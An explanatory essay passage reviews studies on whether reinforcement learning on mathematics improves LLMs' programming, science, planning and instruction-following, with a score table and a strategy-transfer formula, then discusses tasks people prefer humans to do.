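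Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most hadn't carried their gains over to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter most, so they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers, improved its mathematics, programming and science. Imitating worked solutions from a larger model improved its mathematics but made it worse at some other tasks. For example, its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 percent.

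In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model and Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table gives scores in percent before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics only.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
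| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The planning scores are somewhat suspect. Both teams started from the same Qwen model, yet one measured 10.7 percent before training and the other 54.3 percent. The teams probably presented the questions or read the answers differently, and much of the apparent 55-point gain probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

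Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses with a simplified model in which an AI system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training changes how often it picks each strategy, and the change spreads to other tasks in proportion to how similar they look to the system. For a single training problem x and a new task x′, the rule is

new P(z | x′) ∝ old P(z | x′) × [new P(z | x) / old P(z | x)]ᶜ

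where P(z | x) is the probability of picking strategy z for problem x, and c measures how similar the two tasks look. Suppose the system picks each of two strategies half the time on both tasks, and training on mathematics raises the first to 90 percent. If c is 0.5, the odds in favour of the first strategy on the new task rise from 1 to √(0.9/0.1), which is 3. The system now picks it 75 percent of the time. This is good news if the first strategy works on the new task. If only the second one works, its chance of success has halved.

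Mathematics may not be special as a training ground. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score on a programming test rose from 58.5 to 82.9 percent. When they trained the same starting model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring the replies, its programming score rose almost as much, to 82.3 percent. It also came within a point of the mathematics-trained model on a mathematics test. Mathematics training helped much less with conversation. On a test of open-ended conversation, marked by another language model, it raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9 percent, while chat training raised it to 61.2 percent.

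Other results conflict. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks mathematics the best of four training subjects, with a gain of up to 25.9 points on general questions, though its figures are statistical bounds rather than plain test scores. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on any of four subjects improved mathematics, but that skill at logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the model practised them.

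Skill in mathematics evidently does carry over to some tasks, especially programming, but nobody can yet predict which. These experiments also used models that were small by 2026 standards, and every test had a written answer, so the results can't show whether a model that proves theorems would be any better at calming an angry customer or loading a dishwasher.

### When people want a human

Some tasks will stay with people for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet crowds still follow the world championship between two people. A useful test is to imagine a machine that does the job perfectly and ask whether the customer would be satisfied. Nearly everyone would be satisfied with a machine that unblocked a drain, but wedding guests want to hear the bride's sister give her own speech, even if she gives it badly.

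When people don't use AI for a task, that is weak evidence that AI can't do it. They may distrust the systems, and that distrust may fade as the systems prove reliable. They may also want a person to do the task. A nursing patient, for example, may be glad to have a machine lift him out of bed and still want a person to sit with him afterwards.

Sometimes people prefer a machine to a person. Market Business News reports that the home robot NEO, from the company 1X, will come with the option of a remote human operator for chores it can't do alone. Some buyers would probably prefer a clumsier robot to one that lets a stranger look around their bedroom.

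Whether the task is digital doesn't matter much either. A letter of condolence is only text, and a language model can write a good one in seconds. But the widow who receives it wants to know that a friend spent time thinking about her husband.
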